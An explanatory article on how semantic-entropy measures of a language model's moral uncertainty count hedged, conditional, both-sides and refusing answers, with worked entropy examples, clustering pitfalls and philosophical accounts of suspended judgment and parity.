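# How hedged, abstaining and context-dependent answers are counted in semantic-entropy estimates of moral uncertainty

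## Semantic entropy and the answers that give no verdict

Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a large language model is about its answer to a question. A researcher asks the model the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes the entropy of those groups. The entropy is zero when every answer has the same meaning and grows as the answers spread more evenly over more meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure for questions of fact. Other researchers have since applied it, or similar measures, to moral questions to estimate how unsettled a model's moral judgments are.

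A model may answer a moral question without giving a verdict, which rarely happens with trivia questions. Asked whether it is wrong to lie to a dying relative, a model may say that the lie is permissible or that it is wrong, but it may also say that it depends, set out both sides without choosing, or decline to judge. Such an answer has a meaning, so it could form its own group. The researcher must decide whether it should, because the entropy formula works either way, and the decision can more than double or halve the resulting entropy.

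### How the measure works

To estimate semantic entropy, a researcher randomly samples several of the model's answers to one fixed prompt, so answers to which the model assigns a higher probability tend to appear more often. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the *Nature* paper that made the method widely known, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten answers per question, changing only the random seed.

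The next step is to group the answers into semantic clusters. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each logically implies the other in the context of the question, a test known as bidirectional entailment. "Paris" by itself implies nothing, but as replies to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" imply each other. A small language model trained to recognise entailment or a suitably prompted general-purpose model can make these comparisons, though both make errors. Two answers that mean the same as a third also mean the same as each other, so each new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing cluster.

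The researcher then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, rescales the sums so that they total 1, and computes

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of cluster c and the sum runs over all clusters. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Two equally likely meanings give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and a single meaning gives 0.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. If we treat these as three different answers, the entropy is 1.36 bits. If we group the two Paris answers into one cluster, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.47 bits. (The example comes from Kuhn and colleagues, who report 0.94 and 0.33 because they use natural logarithms.) Clustering keeps uncertainty about how to phrase an answer from being counted as uncertainty about the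 answer itself.

Output probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. For these models, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a discrete version of semantic entropy that needs only counts. In this version, p(c) is the number of sampled answers in cluster c divided by the total number sampled. If seven out of ten answers mean "Paris", then p is 0.7 for that cluster. They found that the discrete version performed about as well as the full version.

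The discrete estimate tends to be too low when samples are few, because rare meanings may not appear. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the shortfall and proposed a correction. Under a simple assumption about how quickly meanings become rarer, they expect ten samples to miss at least one meaning whenever more than four exist. A moral question easily has more than four if each way of not answering counts as a meaning. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) changes the clustering step, grouping answers by their distance in a numerical representation of meaning instead of testing for entailment, and then computes the same kind of entropy.

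### What it was built to detect

Researchers in 2023 and 2024 used semantic entropy to detect a kind of factual error that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulation, in which an answer is both wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed would have produced a different one. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes an incorrect one, under identical instructions. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without clustering.

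All of those tests relied on an answer key, which was used to score the method and also helped settle questions of design. OATML, the Oxford laboratory where the method originated, explains in its summary *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that the team changed its formula for estimating entropy between the two papers because the new one gave much better results. A contested moral question has no answer key, so researchers can't choose a way of counting "it depends" by comparing scores. They have to choose based on what the answers mean and what the entropy estimate is for.

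Refusals were also a side issue in the original work. The prompts asked for one brief sentence, and the open models in the main experiments seldom refused. GPT-4 often refused in an experiment on biographies, and the team wrote a special rule for those refusals.

OATML warn that semantic entropy misses errors that training has made consistent, and this limit carries over to ethics. A model that answers "permissible" twenty times out of twenty has an entropy of zero whether or not the act is permissible, because semantic entropy measures only the spread of the answers.

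Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the data, and more information does not reduce it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin toss, for which no amount of training yields a better forecast than 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model lacks, and more information can reduce it. Farquhar and colleagues did not try to separate the two. A single entropy figure from a single prompt cannot separate them either, because doing so requires a comparison across wordings or models.

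### Kinds of answer to a moral question

The first large application to ethics, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), avoided the problem of non-answers by design. It gave 28 models 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions. Some were easy (whether to stop for a pedestrian) and about half were not (whether to tell a white lie). Its "action entropy" is semantic entropy with the clusters fixed beforehand as the two listed actions, so an answer that chose neither belonged to no cluster. *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024) used an entropy over meanings to check whether models answered paraphrases of the same moral query consistently, because consistency can be measured even where no answer is correct.

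Later work has included the missing answers in the entropy calculation. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For 200 of the disputes, they sampled fifteen judgments from each model and computed entropy over five categories. Four assign blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, and the fifth is "No Verdict".

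Answers vary more than a single "No Verdict" label can show. The table sorts them into six kinds and gives an invented example of each, in reply to the question "Is it wrong to lie to a dying relative to spare them distress?"

| Kind of answer | Invented example | Does it settle the question? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | "No, it isn't wrong. Their comfort matters more now." | Yes |
| Hedged verdict | "It's probably permissible, though I'm not certain." | Yes, with doubt |
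| Conditional answer | "It depends on whether they have asked for the truth." | No |
| Both-sides summary | "Honesty shows respect, and a kind lie may spare them pain. People weigh these differently." | No |
| Statement of not knowing | "I don't know whether that would be wrong." | No |
| Refusal | "That's a personal matter, and I won't judge it." | No |

The last four are non-verdict answers. "Either choice is permissible" is a verdict, although it resembles them, because it answers the question by implying that the lie is not wrong. Anyone who thinks the lie is wrong must disagree with it. A both-sides summary has no such implication, so people on either side of the dispute could accept every sentence of it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's scheme makes the same distinction between "No One At Fault" and "No Verdict", but the distinction is hard to apply. When two people sorted 100 free-form replies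 into the scheme's five categories, they agreed on only 66% of them, and their disagreements were concentrated at this boundary and one other.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, had a similar but much smaller problem. He asked frontier models to state a decision on moral dilemmas in their own words, and had two other models record which course each answer chose, if any. The two recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and all 159 disagreements were about whether an answer had chosen a course at all.

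Hedged verdicts are another borderline case of answers that give no verdict. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on when models decline to answer, describes abstention as a spectrum and counts "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. The instructions for the automatic grader in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models hold back on unanswerable questions, give "I am not sure" as an example of abstaining and exclude direct answers that lack sufficient caveats. Under those instructions, "probably permissible" with enough caveats could therefore count as an abstention. For moral uncertainty, it seems better to count such a reply as a verdict, since it leans one way, and to treat the strength of the lean separately.

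The survey's list of abstaining expressions includes counterparts of the both-sides summary (several perspectives with no preference), the statement of not knowing and the plain refusal, but it has no separate entry for "it depends". This gap matters for ethics because a conditional answer may be the most accurate one available. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) argues this using the question of whether a company should put profit or employee well-being first. The answer depends on how much weight each consideration gets, which the question does not specify, so a model that picks one side has brought in a moral framework of its own. On this view, a conditional answer or a refusal can be a way of staying correct. The paper's list of possible answers also includes "balanced approach", which is a third verdict rather than an abstention.

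Refusals also differ in the reasons given for them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts models' refusals by stated reason: none, a lack of capacity, the provider's policy, or the wrongness of the request. The prompts were harmful requests, not moral questions, but most of the reasons have obvious counterparts in responses to moral questions. For example, "As an AI I have no moral views" gives a lack of capacity as the reason, and "my guidelines don't let me take sides" gives policy. Neither answers the moral question, so both count as refusals here, whatever the reason indicates about the model's uncertainty.

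### Twenty answers and the grouping rule

Suppose a model answers the question about the dying relative twenty times. Nine answers are "permissible" and three are "wrong". The other eight are non-verdict answers: four conditionals, two both-sides summaries and two refusals. These invented figures leave out hedged verdicts and statements of not knowing to keep the arithmetic short. The non-verdict share, r, is 8/20, or 0.4.

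With five clusters the discrete estimator gives 2.06 bits. That figure runs together several different sources of variety, and an old property of entropy pulls them apart. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, required of any measure of uncertainty that it come out the same when one breaks a choice into two successive choices, provided that the later choice counts only as often as it arises. He showed that, given two other mild conditions, only −Σ p log p will do, up to the unit of measurement. Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011), in *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, note that the requirement goes by the name of the grouping rule, and that it is a special case of a property called strong additivity. For answers that fall into verdicts and non-verdicts, it reads

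H(all) = h(r) + (1 − r) H(verdicts) + r H(kinds of non-verdict answer),

where h(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r) is the entropy of a two-way split.

The proof splits the entropy sum into verdicts and non-verdicts. A verdict that makes up a fraction q of the verdicts makes up (1 − r)q of all the answers, and log((1 − r)q) = log(1 − r) + log q. Summing −(1 − r)q log((1 − r)q) over the verdicts therefore gives −(1 − r) log(1 − r) + (1 − r) H(verdicts). The non-verdict answers work the same way with r in place of 1 − r, so their first term is −r log r. Adding −(1 − r) log(1 − r) and −r log r gives h(r).

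h(r) is the uncertainty over whether the model will give a verdict at all. It is largest, at 1 bit, when half the answers give a verdict, and zero when all or none do. In the example it is 0.97 bits. H(verdicts) is the disagreement between "permissible" and "wrong" among the twelve answers that give a verdict. They split nine to three, which gives 0.81 bits, and weighting this by their 60% share of all answers reduces it to 0.49. H(kinds of non-verdict answer) is the variety among the other eight answers. They split four, two and two, which gives 1.5 bits, and weighting this by their 40% share reduces it to 0.60.

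So less than a quarter of the 2.06 bits comes from disagreement about right and wrong. The rest comes from whether the model gives a verdict and from the form its answer takes when it does not. Under the same formula, a model that always refuses in the same way has an entropy of zero, as does a model that always answers "wrong".

How much this matters depends on r, the share of answers that give no verdict, which varies with how the question is asked. In Huang's study, where the prompt called for a decision, 97.5% of about 23,000 answers were classified as committed by both recorders. Even an r of 2% adds 0.14 bits through h(r), which is small compared with the example but not compared with the entropy of a model whose verdicts hardly vary.

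Researchers can count the eight answers in four main ways. They can treat the answers as separate categories alongside the verdicts, which gives an entropy of 2.06 bits if the three kinds stay apart and 1.46 bits if they form one cluster. They can treat them as evidence of uncertainty, for instance by dividing them evenly between "permissible" and "wrong", which changes the counts from nine and three to thirteen and seven and gives 0.93 bits. They can treat them as missing data and compute the entropy of the twelve verdicts alone, which is 0.81 bits. The fourth way applies only to the conditional answers. Researchers can treat "it depends on whether they have asked for the truth" as two verdicts, one for a relative who has asked and one for a relative who has not.

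## What clustering by entailment does with non-verdict answers

Unlike all four treatments, which begin by picking out the answers that give no verdict, the standard method puts every answer through the same entailment test. An "it depends" answer goes into whatever cluster the test produces, often a cluster of its own.

### Strict and loose entailment

Farquhar and colleagues required strict bidirectional entailment in their main experiments. In the biography experiment they accepted one-way entailment, as long as neither answer contradicted the other, and called this a "non-defeating" check. They loosened the test because DeBERTa, the small entailment model that worked best on the biographies, missed slightly more true entailments than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. The looser test carried little risk there because the prompt asked for a name, place or thing in as few words as possible, partly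 to keep GPT-4 from giving long, heavily hedged answers. Replies to moral questions are often long and hedged, and the two versions of the test cluster them differently.

The table shows the results of applying both versions to invented pairs of answers. The answers that mention consent or the law are responses to "Is it wrong to record a private conversation?", and the others are responses to the question about the dying relative.

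| First answer | Second answer | First entails second? | Second entails first? | Strict test | Loose test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I won't judge that." | "I'm not going to judge that." | Yes | Yes | One cluster | One cluster |
| "My guidelines don't let me judge that." | "As an AI, I have no moral views." | No | No | Two | Two |
| "It depends on consent." | "It depends on the law." | No | No | Two | Two |
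| "It depends on consent." | "It depends." | Yes | No | Two | One |
| "No, it isn't wrong." | A both-sides summary | No | No | Two | Two |
| The same summary, ending "but on balance it isn't wrong" | A both-sides summary | Yes | No | Two | One |
| "It's permissible." | "It's probably permissible." | Yes | No | Two | One |

Refusals without reasons entail each other, so they form one cluster. Different reasons split that cluster. A model asked whether a lie was wrong might reply "My guidelines don't let me judge" or "I have no moral views." Neither reply entails the other, because a model could have such guidelines and still have moral views, or have neither. The extra clusters then reflect differences between the stated reasons, which have nothing to do with the lie. Conditional answers split in a similar way. "It depends on consent" and "It depends on the law" are compatible answers to whether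 a recording is wrong, but neither entails the other.

A both-sides summary never entails a verdict, but an answer that sets out the same considerations and then gives a verdict can entail the summary. The loose test merges the two, and it would also merge the summary with an answer that ended "but on balance it is wrong".

The last row depends on the logic of "probably". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, count the step from "must" to "probably" as valid and the step from "probably" to "certain" as invalid. By the same reasoning, "the lie is permissible" entails "the lie is probably permissible", but not the other way round. "Probably" suggests doubt that a flat verdict doesn't, but this doesn't make the two answers contradictory.

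The strict test separates a hedged verdict from its unhedged form, and the loose test merges them. If four of the nine "permissible" answers in the twenty-answer example had been "probably permissible", the entropy of the twelve verdicts would be 1.55 bits under the strict test and 0.81 under the loose one. Under the strict test, "probably permissible" counts as being as different from "permissible" as "wrong" is, while under the loose test the hedge is ignored.

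### Answers that differ only in detail

The strict test can separate answers that differ only in detail, even when none is hedged. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the answers formed two clusters and the method wrongly flagged a likely confabulation. The researchers comment that the difference probably did not matter in that context.

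Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) report an extreme case in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*. Several samples correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia but added invented details about its region or history. Answers without these details did not entail them, so entropy rose almost to its maximum even though nearly all the samples agreed. They fixed this by clustering only the final number or the last sentence of each answer. That fix doesn't carry over easily to ethics, where the last sentence may give the reason but not the verdict, as in "No, it isn't wrong. Their comfort matters more now."

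Longer answers have more details to differ on. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of a model's answers and the number of clusters on one set of factual questions. That model's answers averaged about four words across the paper's five question sets, whereas replies to moral questions often run to several sentences. If every answer forms its own cluster, the discrete estimate equals the logarithm of the number of samples, which is 4.32 bits for twenty answers regardless of their content.

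The twenty-answer example has an entropy of 2.06 bits if the four conditional answers form one cluster. If each names a different condition, the strict test puts them in four clusters and the entropy rises to 2.46 bits. The increase is 0.2 × log₂ 4 = 0.4 bits by the grouping rule, because the conditionals are a fifth of the answers and now split four ways. The verdicts' nine-to-three split still contributes 0.49 bits.

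This kind of inflation grows with sample size. When each non-verdict answer forms its own cluster, the variety among them contributes r log₂(rN) bits, where N is the number of answers sampled. That is 1.2 bits for eight non-verdict answers out of twenty, and 2.13 bits for forty out of a hundred. Disagreement between two verdicts contributes at most 1 bit.

### Why the order of the answers can matter

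Farquhar and colleagues compared each new answer only with a cluster's first member. This shortcut is safe only if matching is transitive, and matching is not transitive under the loose test. "It depends on consent" and "it depends on the law" each entail "it depends" but do not entail each other. If "it depends" comes first, the other two join it and the entropy of the three answers is zero. If "it depends on consent" comes first, "it depends" joins it, "it depends on the law" starts a new cluster, and the entropy is 0.92 bits.

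The same thing can happen to opposed verdicts. Suppose that all twelve verdicts in the example set out both considerations before choosing, while the conditionals still form one cluster and the refusals another. The loose test then gives three different results for the same twenty answers:

| First answer sampled | Resulting clusters | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A both-sides summary | 14, 4, 2 | 1.16 bits |
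| "Permissible" | 11, 4, 3, 2 | 1.68 bits |
| "Wrong" | 9, 5, 4, 2 | 1.81 bits |

In the first row, "permissible" and "wrong" share a cluster because the algorithm compares each with the summary and never with each other. The strict test gives 2.06 bits in any order if the entailment judgments are correct. If some are incorrect, its result can depend on order too. Li and Du (2026) raise this among other objections to the strict test in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*.

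The order of the samples made little difference in a test on computer code. *Functional Entropy* (2026) reports an experiment that shuffled ten sampled programs ten times for each of 100 problems and recomputed the uncertainty scores. Scores from different shuffles correlated above 0.82 in all twelve settings and above 0.94 in ten. But two programs either do the same thing or they don't, so code has few counterparts to a bare "it depends", which can match two answers that don't match each other.

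One way to remove the dependence on order is to compare all pairs and put any answers connected by a chain of matches in one cluster. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that interpret images, does this with strict matches. With loose matches, a single both-sides summary could put "permissible" and "wrong" in the same cluster, whatever the order. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) describes a similar procedure, in which a claim joins a cluster if it matches any one member. A second algorithm then breaks up the larger clusters, which is a partial safeguard against such links.

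### How reliable the entailment judgments are

All of this assumes that the judge recognises entailment correctly. McCabe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer 131 short questions, such as "Name a continent on Earth", 100 times each, and compared automatic clustering of the answers with a person's sorting. On questions where the person found only one meaning, clustering agreed with the person on 80% of pairs of answers when a language model was the judge, and on 89% when a small entailment model was. The other pairs were wrongly split into different clusters, even though the answers were much simpler than a discussion of honesty and kindness.

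Judges also make false merges. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports an audit of 200 pairs of trivia answers that a small entailment model had merged, in which 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. On those trivia tasks, entailment clustering was 1.1 to 2.6 points worse on a 100-point scale than exact text matching at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Longer texts are harder for small entailment models. *SeSE* (2025) compared how well different models matched long answers with short claims, and reports that DeBERTa did poorly and GPT-5 had no notable advantage over the cheaper GPT-5-mini. Some studies also shorten the texts. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) used strict clustering with DeBERTa and, in some runs, limited each pair of answers to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in total. Such a limit can cut off a verdict at the end of a moral answer,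 so that "here are both sides, and on balance it is wrong" becomes a summary of both sides.

Including the question can also cause errors. Pishehvar and colleagues found that putting answers into a "Question: ... Answer: ..." template made DeBERTa miss entailments even between nearly identical answers, so they turned the template off. Without the question, however, "No" is ambiguous to a judge, because it could mean that the lie is wrong or that it isn't.

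Most pairs that include a non-verdict answer are "neutral", meaning that neither entailment nor contradiction holds. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) also applies this label to pairs that differ in specificity, and cites evidence that human annotators agree much less on neutral pairs than on entailment or contradiction pairs. Entailment models learn from those annotations, so they are probably least reliable on pairs with a non-verdict answer.

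Hasan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on hedges. They gave 29 models, most of them open-weight, 14,320 yes-or-no questions about inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". A typical question states that someone will probably be at a party and asks whether they might be there. The researchers scored each model by its accuracy on questions where the correct answer was "yes" or on those where it was "no", whichever was lower, to expose models that favour one answer. Only nine of the 29 beat chance. Negating the same question in different ways changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.

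The items were about parties and similar activities rather than right and wrong, but a clustering judge has to make the same inference when it compares "permissible" with "probably permissible". A judge biased towards "yes" would merge the two answers under either test, and one biased towards "no" would split them, along with plain paraphrases. The judge in *VISTA*, a small open model called Qwen3-4B-Instruct, answers yes-or-no questions of this sort, with instructions to ignore differences in detail and compare core claims. Those instructions should help with the BSkyB dates, but they don't specify whether "probably" is part of the core claim.

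### Measuring degrees of similarity

*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) replaces all-or-nothing clusters with degrees of similarity. Ordinary semantic entropy gives the same result for three closely related meanings as for three unrelated ones if the cluster sizes match. The paper's method instead puts the similarities between answers into a square matrix, scaled so that the diagonal adds up to 1, and computes the matrix's von Neumann entropy, −Σ λ log λ, where the λ are its eigenvalues. The paper proves that this reduces to ordinary semantic entropy for a suitable matrix in which answers from different clusters have zero similarity.

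Suppose the three answers are "permissible", "wrong" and "it depends", with a similarity of 0 between the two verdicts and 0.5 between "it depends" and each verdict. The eigenvalues are 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10, and the entropy is 1.32 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for three separate clusters and 1 bit for the two verdicts alone. "It depends" therefore adds to the uncertainty, but by less than a separate third verdict would.

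The exact figure depends on how the matrix is built. McCabe and colleagues, following Nikitin and colleagues, score each direction of a pair as 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, then smooth the scores with a heat kernel. With their settings, the same three answers give 1.50 bits.

This scoring places "it depends" between the two verdicts only because that answer is neutral towards both. A refusal is also neutral towards both, so it gets the same position, although it does not obviously lie between them. A judge might also reasonably decide that "it depends" contradicts an unqualified "permissible", which would return the result to 1.58 bits.

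Nguyen and colleagues avoid both clusters and matrices. Their measure is

−(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ),

where n is the number of answers, f(aᵢ, aⱼ) is the similarity of answers i and j, and τ controls how much weight the closest matches get. An answer that is moderately similar to both verdicts raises the inner sums and so lowers the measured uncertainty. They proved that a special choice of f gives back discrete semantic entropy. With ordinary similarities between 0 and 1, however, the measure is always negative, so it can rank questions by uncertainty but can't be read as a number of bits.

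The source of the similarity scores matters especially for moral verdicts. Nikitin and colleagues allow a broad notion of relatedness that includes antonyms, which would make "permissible" and "impermissible" closely related. Li and Du warn that sentence embeddings, which represent texts as points in space, can place contradictory statements close together. Their method, which combines embeddings with entailment scores, performed worst when it relied almost entirely on embeddings.

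Li and Du also let an answer belong partly to several groups, so a both-sides summary could belong partly to "permissible" and partly to "wrong". Partial membership scored better than all-or-nothing membership on all four of their question sets. But the questions were factual, and the score measured how well uncertainty predicted mistakes, so the result does not show that a both-sides summary should count towards both verdicts.

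Graded measures are also harder to decompose. The grouping rule splits von Neumann entropy into a verdict part and a non-verdict part only if every verdict has zero similarity to every non-verdict answer.

### Clusters that the sample missed

Over-splitting also interferes with the correction for small samples. McCabe and colleagues base this correction on the number of clusters that contain only one answer. If n answers form k clusters and f₁ of those clusters contain one answer, the Good–Turing estimate of the true number of clusters is kn/(n − f₁). Their method combines this with a second estimate based on entailment scores. Across five models and four sets of questions, the method brought ten-sample estimates closer to a reference value from 100 samples.

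*Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) instead fits a distribution with a preset allowance for unseen meanings. Both corrections take the clusters as given.

In the twenty-answer example, grouping the four conditionals together gives five clusters, each with more than one answer, and the Good–Turing estimate of the number of clusters is five. If each conditional has its own cluster, there are eight clusters, four of them with one answer each, and the estimate is ten. The Chao–Shen estimator, an older correction from ecology that McCabe and colleagues build on, gives 2.17 bits when the conditionals are grouped and 2.98 bits when they are split. The correction doubles the gap between the two from 0.4 to 0.8 bits.

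The larger figure may be a fair estimate of how many different conditions the model would name if sampled more times. But the added entropy comes from conditions the model might have named, while the verdicts are still split nine to three.

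## The case for counting them as a verdict of their own

A researcher can keep clusters from multiplying by fixing the possible outcomes before sampling. The separate-category treatment adds one outcome, "no verdict", to the list of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's five categories for Reddit disputes work this way. The twenty-answer example then has nine answers under "permissible", three under "wrong" and eight under "no verdict", so

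H = −(0.45 log₂ 0.45 + 0.15 log₂ 0.15 + 0.40 log₂ 0.40) = 1.46 bits.

By the grouping rule, 0.97 bits of the entropy come from whether the model gives a verdict and 0.49 bits from which verdict it gives. The total, 1.46 bits, is close to the three-outcome maximum of 1.58 bits, so the model's next reply is almost as unpredictable as it could be.

The simplest argument for this treatment is that when a model declines to judge, users receive that as an answer. Suppose twenty people each ask about lying to a dying relative. Nine are told they may lie, three are told they may not, and eight are left to decide for themselves. Leaving out the eight gives an entropy of 0.81 bits, but this covers only twelve of the conversations. Splitting them evenly between the two verdicts raises it to 0.93 bits by counting eight verdicts that the model never gave.

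Keeping the category also preserves information. A reader with the counts nine, three and eight can work out the other two figures by dropping the eight or dividing it between the nine and the three, but can't recover the eight from thirteen and seven alone.

### Suspended judgment

A second argument is that dividing non-verdict answers evenly among the verdicts may misrepresent what they mean. It treats "I don't know whether that would be wrong" as half a vote for each side, much like a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.5, but some philosophers think that suspending judgment is a different state from having a middling credence.

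In *Suspended Judgment* (2013), Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgment is an attitude in its own right. She gives counterexamples to the view that it is just believing neither a claim nor its negation, and to several refinements of that view. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they hadn't suspended judgment about it. Thinking about the question isn't enough either, because a person may start to consider it, get interrupted and forget it. Deliberately resisting belief is also not enough. Someone terrified of spiders may refuse to form any view about spiders' eyesight because the thought is unbearable, but this person is avoiding the topic rather than being agnostic about it.

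Friedman's last objection is to the proposal that agnostics lack a belief for reasons to do with evidence. Suppose someone is agnostic about Martians because nobody can find out whether they exist, and NASA then announces a test. The person no longer has that reason for lacking a belief, but can remain agnostic. Friedman concludes that suspending judgment requires an attitude that expresses or amounts to indecision about the question. She says the agnostic about God has "an opinion on the matter: a (roughly) neutral one", though she allows that such a person may favour one side without having decided.

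If she is right, "undecided" is a position that a person can take, and it belongs on the list of outcomes. Both claims are open to dispute. In another paper from 2013, she argued that suspension can't be identified with having a credence between 0 and 1, because rationality sometimes requires a credence of 0 but permits suspension. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) replies that this argument relies on two different notions of rationality and two kinds of missing evidence, and that once these are distinguished, the argument is either invalid or has implausible premises.

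Philosophers also disagree about what suspended judgment is directed at. In a later debate with Matt McGrath, Friedman describes it as a questioning attitude. *Friedman on suspended judgment* (Masny 2018) defends, against her objections, an account on which it consists in a higher-order attitude, such as a belief that one doesn't know the answer. If suspended judgment is an attitude towards the moral question, it can be counted as a third position alongside "permissible" and "wrong". On the higher-order account, it answers a different question, since the lie may be wrong even if the speaker doesn't know that it is. A single entropy over all three outcomes would then combine uncertainty about the lie with uncertainty about the speaker.

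### Options on a par

People may also decline to choose because neither option is better. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang rejects what she calls the Trichotomy Thesis, the claim that two items are incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. She proposes a fourth relation, parity. Elson's *Heaps and Chains* (2014) explains that two options are on a par when they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

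The case for parity begins with what Rabinowicz calls the small-improvement argument. Suppose a cup of tea tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of coffee. If the two were equally good, improving the tea with a little sugar would make it better than the coffee. But the sweetened tea may still seem neither better nor worse than the coffee, so the original cups weren't equally good.

This leaves open whether the tea and the coffee are incomparable. Chang answers with a chaining argument, which starts with a tea clearly worse than the coffee and improves it in small steps. If no small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, the tea at the end is still comparable with the coffee. Elson objects that this resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to make a heap stop being one. He argues that the chaining argument probably fails in the same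 way if "comparable" is vague, and that if the term is precise, the argument either assumes its conclusion or has no force against an opponent.

Chang contrasts her view with epistemicism about hard cases, according to which one option is better or the two are equal, and we don't know which. If the options are on a par, a speaker who replies that neither is better may have nothing left to find out, and counting the reply as doubt would be a mistake. If the epistemicist is right, the reply reflects ignorance of how the options compare.

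Even so, parity supports adding a separate verdict only for answers that say the two options are on a par, not for refusals or statements of not knowing. "They are on a par" is a verdict because it settles how the options compare. If lying to the dying relative and telling the truth are on a par, and no other consideration applies, the lie isn't wrong.

The table compares some typical answers with the two accounts.

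| Answer | Does it express suspended judgment? | Does it express parity? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I don't know whether that would be wrong." | Yes | No, because one option may still be better |
| A both-sides summary | Only if it conveys the speaker's own indecision | No, because it doesn't compare the options overall |
| "It depends on whether they have asked for the truth." | Not fully, because it suggests a verdict for each case | No |
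| "My guidelines don't let me judge that." | No, it resembles avoiding spiders | No |
| "As an AI, I have no moral views." | No, it denies having any attitude to the question | No |
| "The options are on a par." | No | Yes, and it is a verdict |

The reply "There is no right answer" fits neither account. Friedman notes that someone who thinks there is no fact about whether Rick is tall isn't agnostic about his height, and the same seems true of someone who thinks there is no fact about whether a lie is wrong. The table classifies answers by what they express and doesn't show whether a model's refusals come from doubt.

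The philosophical argument supports counting statements of not knowing and some both-sides summaries as a verdict of their own. The case for counting the other non-verdict answers this way depends on the simpler argument that users receive them as replies.

### Coin flips in kidney allocation

People's choices provide some evidence about what a separate outcome captures. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants in an online survey which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependent children. Sixty participants had to choose a patient in each of fifteen pairs. Another 62 saw the same pairs but could also choose to flip a coin, and they chose the coin flip in 275 of 930 responses (about 30%).

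The researchers then tested whether dropping the coin flips, or dividing them evenly between the two patients, would reproduce the forced choices. In the group that had to choose, 83% of the votes went to the more popular patient in each pair. Dropping the flips from the other group's responses gave 89%, and dividing them gave 77%. The researchers rejected both methods at the 1% significance level.

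Two of the pairs show why neither method works reliably. The entropies below are calculated from the published counts.

| | Fifth pair | Tenth pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes with a coin option (more popular patient, less popular patient, flip) | 37, 0, 25 | 22, 5, 35 |
| Votes without a coin option | 51, 9 | 54, 6 |
| Entropy of the forced votes | 0.61 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Entropy after dropping flips | 0 bits | 0.69 bits |
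| Entropy after dividing flips evenly | 0.73 bits | 0.95 bits |
| Entropy with flips as a separate outcome | 0.97 bits | 1.29 bits |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 34 of the 35 people who flipped on the tenth pair would have chosen the more popular patient when forced, but only about 16 of 25 would have on the fifth pair. The samples are small, but they suggest that no fixed rule converts flips into votes, which is a good reason to count flips separately. Counting them separately doesn't recover the forced choices either, and it gives the highest entropy on both pairs, but it does record what participants chose when flipping was an option.

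These entropies measure disagreement among people, whereas semantic entropy measures variation in one model's answers. A coin flip is also closer to a verdict than a refusal is, because it settles how to allocate the kidney even though it leaves open which patient has the stronger claim.

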